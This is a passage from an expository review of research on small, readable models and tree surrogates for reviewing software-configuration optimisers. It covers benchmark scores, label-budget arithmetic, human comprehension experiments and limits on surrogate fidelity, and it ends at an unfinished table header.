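Δ = 100 × (1 − (x − min) / (μ − min))

Here x is the distance between the row the method chose and an imaginary row that is perfect on every goal, μ is the average of this distance over the whole table, and min is the smallest such distance. If μ is 0.6, min is 0.1, and x is 0.2, the score is 80.

Four of the methods are simple. One labels rows at random and keeps the best. LINE picks rows that are unlike those already labelled. LITE uses a naive Bayes classifier to find rows that resemble the good ones more than they resemble the rest, and EZR does the same using distances.

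The three comparison methods are established optimisers. SMAC fits a random forest to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. TPE models the good and bad settings as two separate distributions. DEHB combines old settings into new ones and drops weak candidates early. Ganguly and Menzies ran each method 20 times on each task, with budgets from 6 to 200 labels. The table shows the average scores.

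| Method | 6 labels | 24 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITE | 53 | 77 | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| EZR | 51 | 74 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| LINE | 56 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Random | 54 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 87 |
| SMAC | 50 | 70 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| TPE | 46 | 67 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| DEHB | 42 | 53 | 59 | 60 | 68 |

Ganguly and Menzies write in summary that their methods achieve over 90% of the best reported results with a few dozen labels, but the average scores are lower. With 50 labels, the simple methods averaged between 78 and 83, with a standard deviation of about 20 points across tasks. LITE and EZR needed 200 labels to reach 90. In a 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Menzies reported better figures for a method much like LITE. On 63 tasks, it reached 62% of the optimum with 8 labels, nearly 80% with 16 and close to 90% with 32. The larger collection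 of tasks used by Ganguly and Menzies may contain harder ones.

The simple methods did at least as well as the complicated ones. With 50 labels, LITE was in the statistically best group on 82% of tasks and SMAC on 79%. SMAC took over 100 times as long to run as LITE or EZR, though the difference matters little when each label requires an hour of testing.

The set-up may have favoured the simple methods, which choose among rows in the table, while SMAC, TPE and DEHB can propose settings that nobody has measured. In a different experiment, Menzies and colleagues gave each invented row the outcomes of its nearest measured neighbour, and acknowledge that this helps methods that stick to existing rows. DEHB also relies on quick partial tests to discard weak candidates, and these can't be run on a table of finished measurements. This could explain some of its poor results.

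### Why a few dozen labels can be enough

The random method's score of 78 with only 50 labels is surprising at first, but a short calculation explains most of it. Suppose a reviewer would be happy with any row in the best share ε of the table. One random draw misses that share with probability 1 − ε, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. For the reviewer to succeed with probability at least C, this must be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − ε) is negative, gives

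n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05 and C = 0.95, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 draws are enough. The formula does not include the number of rows or the number of inputs.

Ganguly and Menzies describe ε = 0.05 as being content with 95% of the optimum, but the formula only guarantees a row in the top 5% *by rank*, and that row's value may be far from the best. Suppose one configuration out of 10,000 handles 20,000 requests a second and all the others handle fewer than 1,000. Then 59 draws will almost certainly find one of the top 500 configurations, but the chance of finding the exceptional one is only 0.6%. Rank and value match only if the outcomes are spread evenly between the worst and the best, which Ganguly and Menzies assume.

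The difference can be large even without such an extreme case. Rayegan and Menzies (2025), in *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity*, use the same formula to justify a budget of 50 labels. They ignore differences smaller than 0.35 standard deviations and treat the outcomes as a bell curve six standard deviations wide, which gives ε = 0.35/6 ≈ 0.058 and n ≈ 50. But a bell curve is thin at its ends, and only about 0.4% of its area lies more than 2.65 standard deviations above the average, where the last 0.35 of that range begins. With ε = 0.004, the formula requires nearly 750 draws.

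The formula describes blind guessing, so about 59 random draws would also find one of the top 5% of rows in a table with no key variables. Success with a few dozen labels is therefore not evidence that a few variables control the system. LITE's five-point lead over random sampling at 50 labels is a better measure of what its model contributes.

### The "BINGO" test for when simple methods fail

Ganguly and Menzies propose a check that a team can run before relying on a simple method. The check projects the rows onto d dimensions, divides each dimension into b ranges to make b^d buckets, and counts how many buckets contain data. In one table of 10,000 rows, 4 dimensions of 8 ranges made 4,096 buckets, but only 100 contained data. They call this the BINGO effect and reason that a table with 100 distinct situations doesn't need thousands of labels.

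Their test divides the number of occupied buckets by the number of rows. If the ratio is below 0.05, they expect 50 labels to be enough. Between 0.05 and 0.20, they recommend 50 to 100 labels. At 0.20 or more, they expect simple methods to fail. They caution that these thresholds are not guarantees and advise against simple methods for any safety-critical work.

However, no data set could fail the test as published, because the ratio can never reach 0.20. To filter out noise, the procedure counts a bucket as occupied only if it holds at least 2d rows, and d is always between 3 and 8. Every occupied bucket therefore contains at least six rows, so the ratio is at most 1/6, or about 0.17.

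The filter also makes evenly scattered data look clumped. If 10,000 rows fell at random into 4,096 buckets, the average bucket would hold 2.4 rows, and only about 15 buckets would reach the eight rows that the filter requires when d is 4. The ratio would be 0.0015, so the test would strongly favor simple methods for data with no clumps. Without the filter, the same rows would occupy about 3,700 buckets, so a plain count of non-empty buckets would distinguish scattered data from clumped data much better. Researchers would still have to show that this count predicts where simple methods fail.

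### How well EZR's small trees do

In the experiments reported in *Streamlining Software Reviews*, about 50 random labels could beat a more structured search. The paper still argues for building a model, because random sampling finds a good row but produces nothing a team can reuse for the next decision. With a model, the team can judge new options when the experts are busy.

EZR's model is a small decision tree. Menzies and colleagues tested these trees by hiding half of each table, growing a tree from about 50 labelled rows in the other half, and using the tree to rank the hidden rows. They then looked up the true outcomes of the top five and scored the best one. The scale resembles Δ, except that zero is the median row instead of the average.

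In 100,000 trials with random tasks and budgets, a budget of 50 labels and five checks usually gave a score above 85. Raising either number helped only modestly. Extra checks helped more than extra labels, though checks beyond about seven added little. Random sampling with six labels averaged 54 in Ganguly and Menzies's study. The two scales differ somewhat, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the trees learn something useful about which rows are good.

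The trees used fewer than ten variables each, even on tasks with more than a thousand, and scores did not fall as the number of available variables rose. The trees were small partly because they were grown from at most 54 labelled rows, with at least three in each leaf. That allows no more than 18 leaves and 17 questions, so EZR couldn't have grown a tree with hundreds of variables. The more important result is that so few variables were enough to pick out a good row.

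The score depends on a single row, so it doesn't show that the trees predict well in general. A tree whose top five contained the best row in the table and the four worst would still score 100. The score also doesn't measure how the tree ranks the thousands of rows below the top five. This may not matter to a manager who wants a good configuration, but a reviewer who wants to know why the system rejects most configurations would be relying on a part of the tree that the experiment didn't test.

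Menzies and colleagues also round small gaps down to zero, so a row within 0.35 standard deviations of the best one counts as perfect. The tree scores include this rounding. In the same paper, they report results with and without it for another experiment, on a search method called simulated annealing. Without the rounding, the average score over 20 tasks fell from 98 to 94, and the score on a database-tuning task fell from 100 to 91.

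The paper's most detailed example is a tree for planning software projects, which EZR grew from the 10,000 imaginary COCOMO projects. The tree uses 8 of the 24 inputs, including programmer capability, time pressure and the maturity of the development process. The table compares the median project overall with the median project in the tree's best branch.

| | All projects | Best branch |
|---|---|---|
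| Effort | 771 | 379 |
| Thousands of lines of code | 113 | 162 |
| Defects | 4,698 | 4,381 |

The projects in the best branch deliver 43% more code for 49% of the effort. Menzies and colleagues later describe this as a 49% reduction that comes from very high programmer capability. The reduction is 51%, and it belongs to a branch with several conditions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of programmer capability. EZR only recovered part of what the COCOMO formulas already contain, so whether a real team would save half its effort depends on how accurate those formulas are.

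Menzies and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They restrict their claims to tables in which outcomes are expensive to obtain, and they don't expect the results to carry over to text or code generation, vision, speech or safety certification. They also disclose that the same small group wrote EZR, helped assemble the benchmark and carried out the supporting studies, and they say independent replication remains to be done.

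### Where larger models do better

One of those supporting studies contains the clearest evidence against very small models. Rayegan and Menzies compared an earlier version of EZR with five standard prediction methods on 60 tuning tasks. The standard methods learned from every row in the training data, 80% of each table. EZR used 60 labels on most tables with fewer than 20 inputs. On wider tables it usually labelled a tenth of the training rows plus ten more, or 810 labels in most cases and 8,010 in one.

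EZR reached at least 90% of the best method's score on 46 of the 60 tasks, and at least 70% on 55. These figures slightly overstate how well EZR did against the other methods, which each recommended a single row, because EZR could check the ten rows its tree ranked highest and keep the best.

The table shows five of the tasks on which EZR fell far behind. LightGBM builds a long series of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A negative score means the method did worse than the median row.

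| Task | Rows | EZR | Linear regression | Random forest | Neural network | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-W | 65,537 | 53 | 54 | 70 | 54 | 99 |
| SS-X | 86,059 | 66 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| SS-N | 53,663 | 46 | −5 | 81 | 58 | 81 |
| pom3b | 20,001 | 65 | 88 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| coc1000 | 1,001 | 60 | 75 | 62 | 63 | 56 |

The larger model's complexity is clearly justified on SS-W and SS-N, which are both software configuration tasks. On SS-W, only LightGBM came close to the best row, and the neural network did no better than linear regression. On the other three tasks, linear regression did at least as well as any other method. SS-X has only 11 inputs, so a linear model is a list of 11 weights, about as easy to read as a small tree. EZR probably fell short there because it had too few labels or used the wrong kind of small model.

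Someone building a surrogate could avoid the problem on SS-X, because the target model can easily label every row. They might not be able to avoid the problem on SS-W, where capturing the pattern itself seems to require a large model.

Rayegan and Menzies also tested directly whether a few variables are enough. They ranked the inputs in four ways and trained LightGBM on only the top few from each ranking. One ranking came from EZR's trees and another from SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a model's prediction and a baseline among the model's inputs.

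The results support the idea of key variables on many tasks but not all. For a video encoder, using 6 of the 16 inputs gave a score of 100. On SS-W, using all 16 inputs gave 99, while the best set of seven from any of the four rankings gave 74. If SS-W has key variables, either there are more than seven or all four rankings missed some.

EZR also missed some keys. On a task called SS-V, using only the four inputs that SHAP ranked highest scored 95, nearly as much as using all 16, while using EZR's top four scored 63. SHAP was the only ranking that consistently beat EZR's at reaching 90% of the best score, but it needed labels for all the training data, while EZR used at most 150 labels.

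### A readable tree may not be a stable explanation

Rayegan and Menzies conclude that EZR's trees explain decisions more clearly than LIME, SHAP or BreakDown, a method that adds inputs one at a time and records how the prediction changes. They base this on one imaginary project from the coc1000 table, for which they answered questions a user might have, such as what would happen if one input were different. Nobody outside the research team judged the explanations.

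The comparison was also uneven because LIME, SHAP and BreakDown explained a LightGBM model's prediction, while the EZR tree explained its own. Rayegan and Menzies give the LightGBM prediction as 0.50 for LIME and BreakDown but 0.443 for SHAP, so the three methods may not have been explaining the same fitted model. The comparison doesn't test whether an EZR tree can show what a more complex model does.

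The EZR tree does make it easy to answer "what if" questions. The example project passes through questions about team cohesion, staff turnover and other matters, and ends in a leaf with a score of 55. With more capable analysts, it would move to the neighbouring leaf, which has a score of 76. Rayegan and Menzies suggest that a manager could respond by hiring or training analysts. But each leaf contains only two labelled projects, all of them imaginary, so the difference in scores is weak evidence for a hiring plan.

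The advice might also change if someone ran the program again. In *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?* (2026), Rayegan and Menzies grew four EZR trees from coc1000, the same table they had used to show how clear EZR's explanations were. They changed only the random seed, which affects the rows that EZR labels. The trees differed markedly in their structure, the inputs they used and the explanations they implied.

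Such instability does little harm if the only aim is to find a good row, because many different trees can lead to one. But it's a serious problem for a reviewer, who might conclude from one tree that the project needs better analysts and from another that it needs a steadier platform. A reviewer who has seen only one tree can't know that the other exists.

Even a tree that came out the same every time could mislead, because EZR chooses questions by how strongly their answers correlate with good or bad outcomes. In real company records, skilled analysts may tend to work on well-funded projects. A tree could then attribute the effect of funding to the analysts' skill, and a manager who hired better analysts without raising the budget would see less improvement than expected.

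Rayegan and Menzies plan to test a new method that, before growing a tree, removes any input whose link with the outcome disappears once another input is taken into account. They acknowledge that this filter can't determine the direction of causation. For each of the 127 tasks, they will grow 20 ordinary trees and 20 of the new kind and compare how much each kind's performance varies. They will also ask experts on four of the tasks which inputs they believe affect which outcomes, and measure whether the experts agree with one another more than the ordinary trees do. The 2026 paper is a registered report, which sets out the design and statistical tests before the researchers collect results.

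## Do people understand and check small models better?

Menzies's case for model review assumes that people read small models more reliably than large ones. The assumption comes from psychology, and several research groups have tested parts of it on volunteers. Their results depend on the reader's task. Presenting a model in a way that helps people predict its answers can also make them less likely to correct its mistakes.

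### The argument from short-term memory

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, conclude that people best understand models made of small rules that lead quickly to a decision. They base this on an account of expertise by Larkin and colleagues. In this account, an expert has a short-term memory that holds perhaps four to seven items and a very large long-term memory containing many tiny rules of the form "when you see this, do that". When the contents of short-term memory match a rule, the rule changes those contents, which may trigger another rule. Experts therefore move from step to step without stopping to reflect, while novices fill their short-term memory with things they plan to think about later.

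The figure of four to seven is open to dispute. Chen and colleagues mention work by Ma and colleagues, who accept that short-term memory is limited but argue, using evidence from neuroscience, that counting items may be the wrong way to measure it. Even if counting is right, an item can be almost any size. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine letters to one reader and three items to another who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a question about how tightly two pieces of code are coupled may be one item for a developer and several for a lawyer. The maker of a surrogate therefore can't use the theory to decide how many leaves a tree should have.

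The theory also describes a different task from reviewing a model. It explains how experts make fast decisions using rules they already know, and Chen and colleagues illustrate it with emergency doctors, soldiers on guard and stockbrokers. A reviewer usually sees a model's rules for the first time, can refer to them in writing, and may have hours to study them.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

Psychologists developed the *fast-and-frugal tree* to suit this view of the mind. Each question has two branches, and at least one of them ends in a decision. Chen and colleagues give an example that predicts defects in the classes (units of code) of a Java program called log4j. In plain words, it reads:

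```
If the class's coupling to other classes is 4 or less:       no defect
Otherwise, if a message to it invokes over 32 methods:       defect
Otherwise, if any of its data fields are private/protected:  defect
Otherwise, if its average method is under 32.25 bytecodes:   defect
Otherwise:                                                   no defect
```

This tree has four questions, while a full tree of the same depth has 15. The early exit at each of the four levels can lead to "defect" or "no defect", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The program builds a tree for each pattern and keeps the one that scores best on the training data.

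Chen and colleagues' claim that people can read every leaf as a separate rule is only partly true, because a line can depend on the lines before it. The third line above predicts a defect in a class with private data, but only if the class got past the first two lines. If such a class has a coupling of 3, the tree predicts no defect. This dependence seems to make rules harder to interpret. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists, and a fast-and-frugal tree is an if-then-else list.

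Chen and colleagues tested fast-and-frugal trees on data but did not test whether readers understand them. They asked whether the trees predict as well as leading methods, whether they still do so when restricted to the measurements that developers often change, and why they work. The trees did better than the leading defect predictors. Chen and colleagues call a model comprehensible if it consists of small rules that quickly lead to decisions, so fast-and-frugal trees are comprehensible by definition.

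Agrawal, Tu and Menzies (2018), in *Can You Explain That, Better?*, used the same kind of tree to predict which NASA bug reports were severe. Their program sorted the words in the reports into ten topics, and the tree used four of them. It predicted about as well as a support vector machine with thousands of word counts, and Agrawal and colleagues judged it far more comprehensible because it was small. They also contacted the data's original users, who said that earlier rules based on single words had not helped them improve their systems, and that the new topics were relevant and practical. The users' opinion of the topics is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the tree correctly. A reader also has to work out what each topic means. For example, one topic includes the word fragments "unsign", "byte" and "ptr", which Agrawal and colleagues interpreted as being about type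 conversion.

The evidence on people is just as limited for EZR. Menzies and colleagues say that their claims about how easy EZR is to teach come from the first author's classroom experience, and that they have not yet tested them in user studies. These claims also concern the toolkit's source code more than the trees it produces. They warn that "small" does not mean "easy", since someone might read 400 terse lines in one sitting and still have to step through the program to understand it. In his paper on model review, Menzies suggests that experiments on people should also include data-mined imitations of human experts, which other researchers could reuse. Researchers would first have to check those imitations against real experts.

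### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

A small model might help people predict its answers to new cases, notice its mistakes, or follow its good answers and reject its bad ones. Or it might only make them feel that they understand it.

The most informative experiments on these outcomes come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. For some the model used two inputs and for others eight. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The visible two-input model was

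price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Every group saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. Ten of the 12 test apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is much too high because each bathroom adds $350,000 even when there is only one bedroom.

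The table summarises the four experiments. The row on following the model compares the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one, and the last row compares visible models with hidden ones.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Main change | None | Prices divided by ten | People gave their own estimates first | Some people saw a warning about odd apartments |
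| Predicting the model | Visible two-input model easiest | Visible two-input model easiest | Not tested | Not tested |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not tested |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price | Worse with visible models | Worse with visible models | No significant difference | Worse with a visible model, unless people saw the warning |

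The clearest benefit of a small visible model was that people could predict its answers better. In a pilot study for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-input formula estimated prices closer to the model's than other people did, even before they saw its prediction for that apartment. They had probably learned the two coefficients and begun to use them. This fits the memory argument, since the formula was small enough to memorize, but anyone who learned it also learned its mistake about bathrooms.

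Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have gained by following it more closely. Those with the small visible model didn't do so. The third experiment checked this with a different measure, called weight of advice, which is

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. If someone first says $800,000, the model predicts $1,000,000, and the person then settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. Here too the small visible model had no significant advantage over the large hidden one. A modest benefit remains possible, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the size of the first experiment to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

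Seeing the formula made people less likely to correct the price of the apartment with three bathrooms. The number of inputs mattered much less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The later experiments support the second part of this explanation. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment before seeing the model, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. But "overload" is a strong word for the effect of such a short formula. Everyone in the fourth experiment had a two-input model, whose formula was only two multiplications and a subtraction, so even a formula that short can distract people from the case they are judging.

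The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. In the first two experiments, people who had a model estimated the apartment's price less accurately than people who had none, and those who saw a formula did worse than those who didn't. The experiments measured error detection by the prices people gave, so they can't distinguish people who missed the problem from people who noticed it but trusted the model anyway.

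These results still give some support to small models. When people saw the formula, they did worse with the eight-input model than with the two-input one. The visible eight-input model had the worst results of all on predicting the model's output, following the model and estimating ordinary prices, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. If a reviewer is going to see the inside of a model, a smaller one seems better.

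The participants were also doing a different job from a reviewer's. They were laypeople who priced one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to find faults in the formula. The researchers, who did look for faults, saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the odd apartments. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. So the experiments are good evidence that a visible formula doesn't protect someone who is busy with individual cases, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who studies the formula itself.

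In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants saw which inputs had most influenced models' predictions and had to judge which model was more accurate. The number of inputs shown had no detectable effect on their success (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two models with the same number of rules can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules by hand to vary one kind of complexity at a time. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, about which nobody had prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check whether a given recommendation followed from them, or decide whether the recommendation would change if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900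 people for six experiments but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions.

The table shows how many seconds each addition added to the average correct answer.

| Addition | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 0.9 | 1.9 |

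A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. A defect model might define a "busy file" as one that is over 1,000 lines long or has more than five recent editors. Such concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did, and repetition had no statistically significant effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination in full than when they gave it a name and defined it separately. The NASA bug-report tree has only four questions, but it may still be slow to use because each one depends on a topic that the reader has to learn first.

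None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. In one pair of experiments, the rule sets had two, five or ten lines, and people did not make detectably more mistakes with ten, although ten is more than short-term memory is supposed to hold. They had the rules in front of them, needed only the lines that applied, and were told to put accuracy before speed. People did make more mistakes on questions about whether changing one fact would change the answer, and they usually took longer to answer them. Rayegan and Menzies used similar "what if" questions to argue that EZR's trees explain decisions clearly, so it would be worth testing whether people can answer such questions correctly from those trees.

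Smaller rule sets also saved time in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017). The paper describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates on a machine-learning course. The students made predictions using rules learned from credit card data, and took less than half as long with the paper's compact rules as with rules from two older programs. The compact rules also differed in format, allowing several values in one condition, so their size may not explain the whole difference.

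A model's layout also affects how well people can use it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared tables, yes/no trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, which combine several inputs in one condition, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. The loan model described earlier can be written in all four forms, and its original formula, 2i + s ≥ 3, is an oblique rule. People using tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those using the other formats, and they also voted tables the easiest to use.

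Other experiments differ on which layout works best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* mentions one on investment strategies in which trees worked better than tables, and another in which structured text worked better than both when people had to find the conditions that matched a case. The best format probably depends on the task. A reviewer who struggles with a small tree might do better with the same model in a table, and counting leaves would not show this.

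### Feeling that one understands

How easy people find a model to use is a fairly good guide to how quickly they can use it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people generally rated the rule sets that took longer as harder to use. But perceived ease is a much weaker guide to whether people will use a model well. In the first apartment experiment, people with the small visible model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the large hidden one. They did not follow the predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

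Explanations that are easy to understand may even encourage mistakes. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested online whether 200 people could tell what an explanation contained and what it left out. The explanations that people understood most easily were also more likely to be misinterpreted, and people tended to be overconfident when they misread them. A short tree could cause the same problem. The two-leaf surrogate of the loan model, for example, is very easy to read but leaves out savings.

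A shorter model may also be less convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a model, from plausibility, which is how willing people are to accept it as an explanation. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible. The researchers collected almost 3,000 judgements from 390 people on rules that programs had learned from data in four subject areas. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones.

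Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than one part of it. A rule about long files covers at least as many files as a rule about long files with many authors, but the second may sound more like an explanation. Reviewers who judge models by how convincing the models sound may therefore favour unnecessary detail.

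The amount of detail in an explanation can also affect how much people rely on a system. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A brief explanation might therefore make a doctor more careful, but it might also make her ignore good advice.

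### Reading a model is not the same as reading its surrogate

None of these experiments gave people a small tree that imitated a complex model and then tested what they could predict about the complex model. Most tested people on the model they were reading. In the apartment study, the formula shown to participants produced the predictions they saw, and the students in the credit card survey applied the learned rules directly. Lage and colleagues' rules had no working model behind them. The study of influential inputs came closer to how a reviewer would use a surrogate, because its participants judged models from partial descriptions.

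The results on prediction therefore overstate how well people can predict a target model from its surrogate. Suppose a reviewer predicts a surrogate's answer correctly in 90% of cases, and the surrogate agrees with its target in 92%. If there are two possible answers and her mistakes are unrelated to the surrogate's disagreements with the target, she will predict the target correctly in 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 83.6% of cases. The second term covers cases where her mistake cancels out a disagreement. Practice or a better layout could reduce her mistakes, but even a perfect reader of this surrogate would be wrong about the target in 8% of cases.

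## How closely does a small surrogate follow the model it stands for?

A reviewer who understands a surrogate perfectly will still misjudge the target model wherever the two differ. A fidelity score doesn't show where they differ, or how they compare on inputs outside the test, so a surrogate with an excellent score can still be badly wrong about the cases the reviewer cares about.

### One surrogate, several scores

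Suppose a target model estimates four patients' risk of complications, and a surrogate with two leaves imitates it.

| Patient | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Surrogate | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

If the hospital flags every patient above 50%, both models flag C and D, so they agree on 100% of patients. If it flags patients above 85%, the target flags D and the surrogate flags nobody, so agreement falls to 75%.

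R² compares the probabilities themselves. If f is the target's output, g is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the target's average output over the chosen inputs, then

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

A surrogate that always gave the target's average would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. Over all four patients, R² is 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.96. Over C and D alone, it is 1 − 0.01/0.005 = −1. The surrogate separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones very well, but it can't distinguish C from D. Despite the overall score of 0.96, a reviewer would learn nothing from it about how the target ranks high-risk patients.

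A third measure is the worst case, which *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines as the largest difference between the two models' outputs over all possible inputs. For these four patients, it is 10 percentage points. The worst case depends only on which inputs count as possible, not on how common they are. Testing usually can't establish it, because a sample may miss the input where the models differ most. For models that answer only yes or no, the worst case shows only whether they agree on every input.

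### A simpler surrogate must differ somewhere

Rao proves that a surrogate much simpler than its target must give a different answer on at least one input. The proof measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a model's answers. If K(f) is the target's complexity and K(g) is the surrogate's, the theorem applies whenever

K(g) < K(f) − c

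where c is a fixed allowance for the choice of programming language. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the surrogate agreed with the target on every input. Then the surrogate's short program would also produce all of the target's answers, so the target's shortest program could be no longer than the surrogate's. That contradicts the assumption that the target is more complex.

The theorem doesn't establish how often the models differ or on which inputs. They might disagree on one input in a billion or on half of them. A large network can still have a small perfect surrogate. For example, a network with a million weights might have learned only the loan rule 2i + s ≥ 3, which a very short program can compute. Since no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, a reviewer can't use the theorem to check whether a particular surrogate is too small.

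A simpler surrogate can have zero average error, although Rao also claims that it must have some. For example, a target might apply a one-line rule to adults and an enormous table of exceptions to children. If the hospital treats only adults, the one-line rule matches the target for every patient it will be used on.

Rao also claims that if a target's yes/no answers come from coin flips, almost any shorter surrogate would disagree with it on at least a quarter of inputs. The paper's calculation supports this only for surrogates less than about 18% as long as the target. A longer surrogate that stored 60% of the answers and answered "no" to everything else would still be shorter than the target, but would disagree with it on only about 20% of inputs.

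A more useful result gives a size that is always large enough. Suppose a target has d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Divide each input into m equal ranges and let the surrogate give one constant answer in each of the m^d resulting cells. Its error is nowhere more than δ if

m ≥ L√d / (2δ)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs need 8 ranges each, or 64 cells in total. Ten inputs need 16 ranges each, or about 1.1 trillion cells. Many targets need far fewer, but the calculation shows why Menzies's "keys" would matter so much for surrogates. If only two of a target's inputs affected its output, 64 cells would be enough, however many other inputs it had.

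### Parity, the worst target for a tree

*Parity* is a simple rule that small decision trees can't imitate at all. Suppose a target model has ten on/off inputs and answers yes when an odd number of them are on. Suppose also that all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of inputs are equally common.

Suppose a decision tree stands in for a target model that outputs whether an odd number of its ten inputs are on. A path that tests nine inputs leaves the tenth unknown. The tenth is on in half of the cases that reach the end of the path, so exactly half of those cases have an odd number of inputs on, and the leaf's answer is right half of the time. The same is true of any path that tests fewer than ten inputs. A tree with 512 leaves and nine tests on every path therefore agrees with the target on 50% of input combinations, no better than a tree that always outputs yes.

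If changing any one of a model's ten yes/no inputs always reverses its answer, a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to match it perfectly, one for each combination of inputs. Even 90% fidelity takes at least 820 leaves reached by testing all ten inputs, because the tree gets only half of the other 204 combinations right (820 + 102 = 922). A linear surrogate does no better than a small tree. Its best fit gives every input a weight of zero, which wrongly suggests that no input matters.

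One sentence can describe the parity function exactly, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny and Rao's theorem doesn't rule out a short, perfect surrogate. The difficulty comes entirely from using a tree as the surrogate. Few real models behave like parity on all their inputs, but the example shows that no fixed number of leaves guarantees even moderate fidelity.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a surrogate has 95% fidelity when tested on 10,000 people, so it disagrees with the target about 500 of them. If 400 of those disagreements fall in a group of 800 people, fidelity is 50% for that group and 98.9% for the other 9,200. A reviewer who saw only the average could not tell this surrogate from one whose disagreements were spread evenly.

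Measuring each group separately requires enough cases from each. A random test sample of 1,000 would contain about 80 people from the smaller group, and an estimate of 50% from 80 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The reviewer can reduce the margin by sending the target more cases from that group.

Rare behaviour is harder to find because the reviewer may not know which cases to send. If one input in a million triggers some behaviour, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of including such an input, and a 95% chance would take about three million queries. A surrogate without the behaviour could still match the target on 99.9999% of inputs, so even a very high fidelity score is no evidence that the target lacks rare and dangerous behaviour.

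### Fidelity gaps between social groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much surrogates' fidelity varies between groups in four real data sets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each data set, then imitated both with several kinds of surrogate. The global surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The table shows how many percentage points the worst group's fidelity fell below the average when the target was a neural network.

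| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
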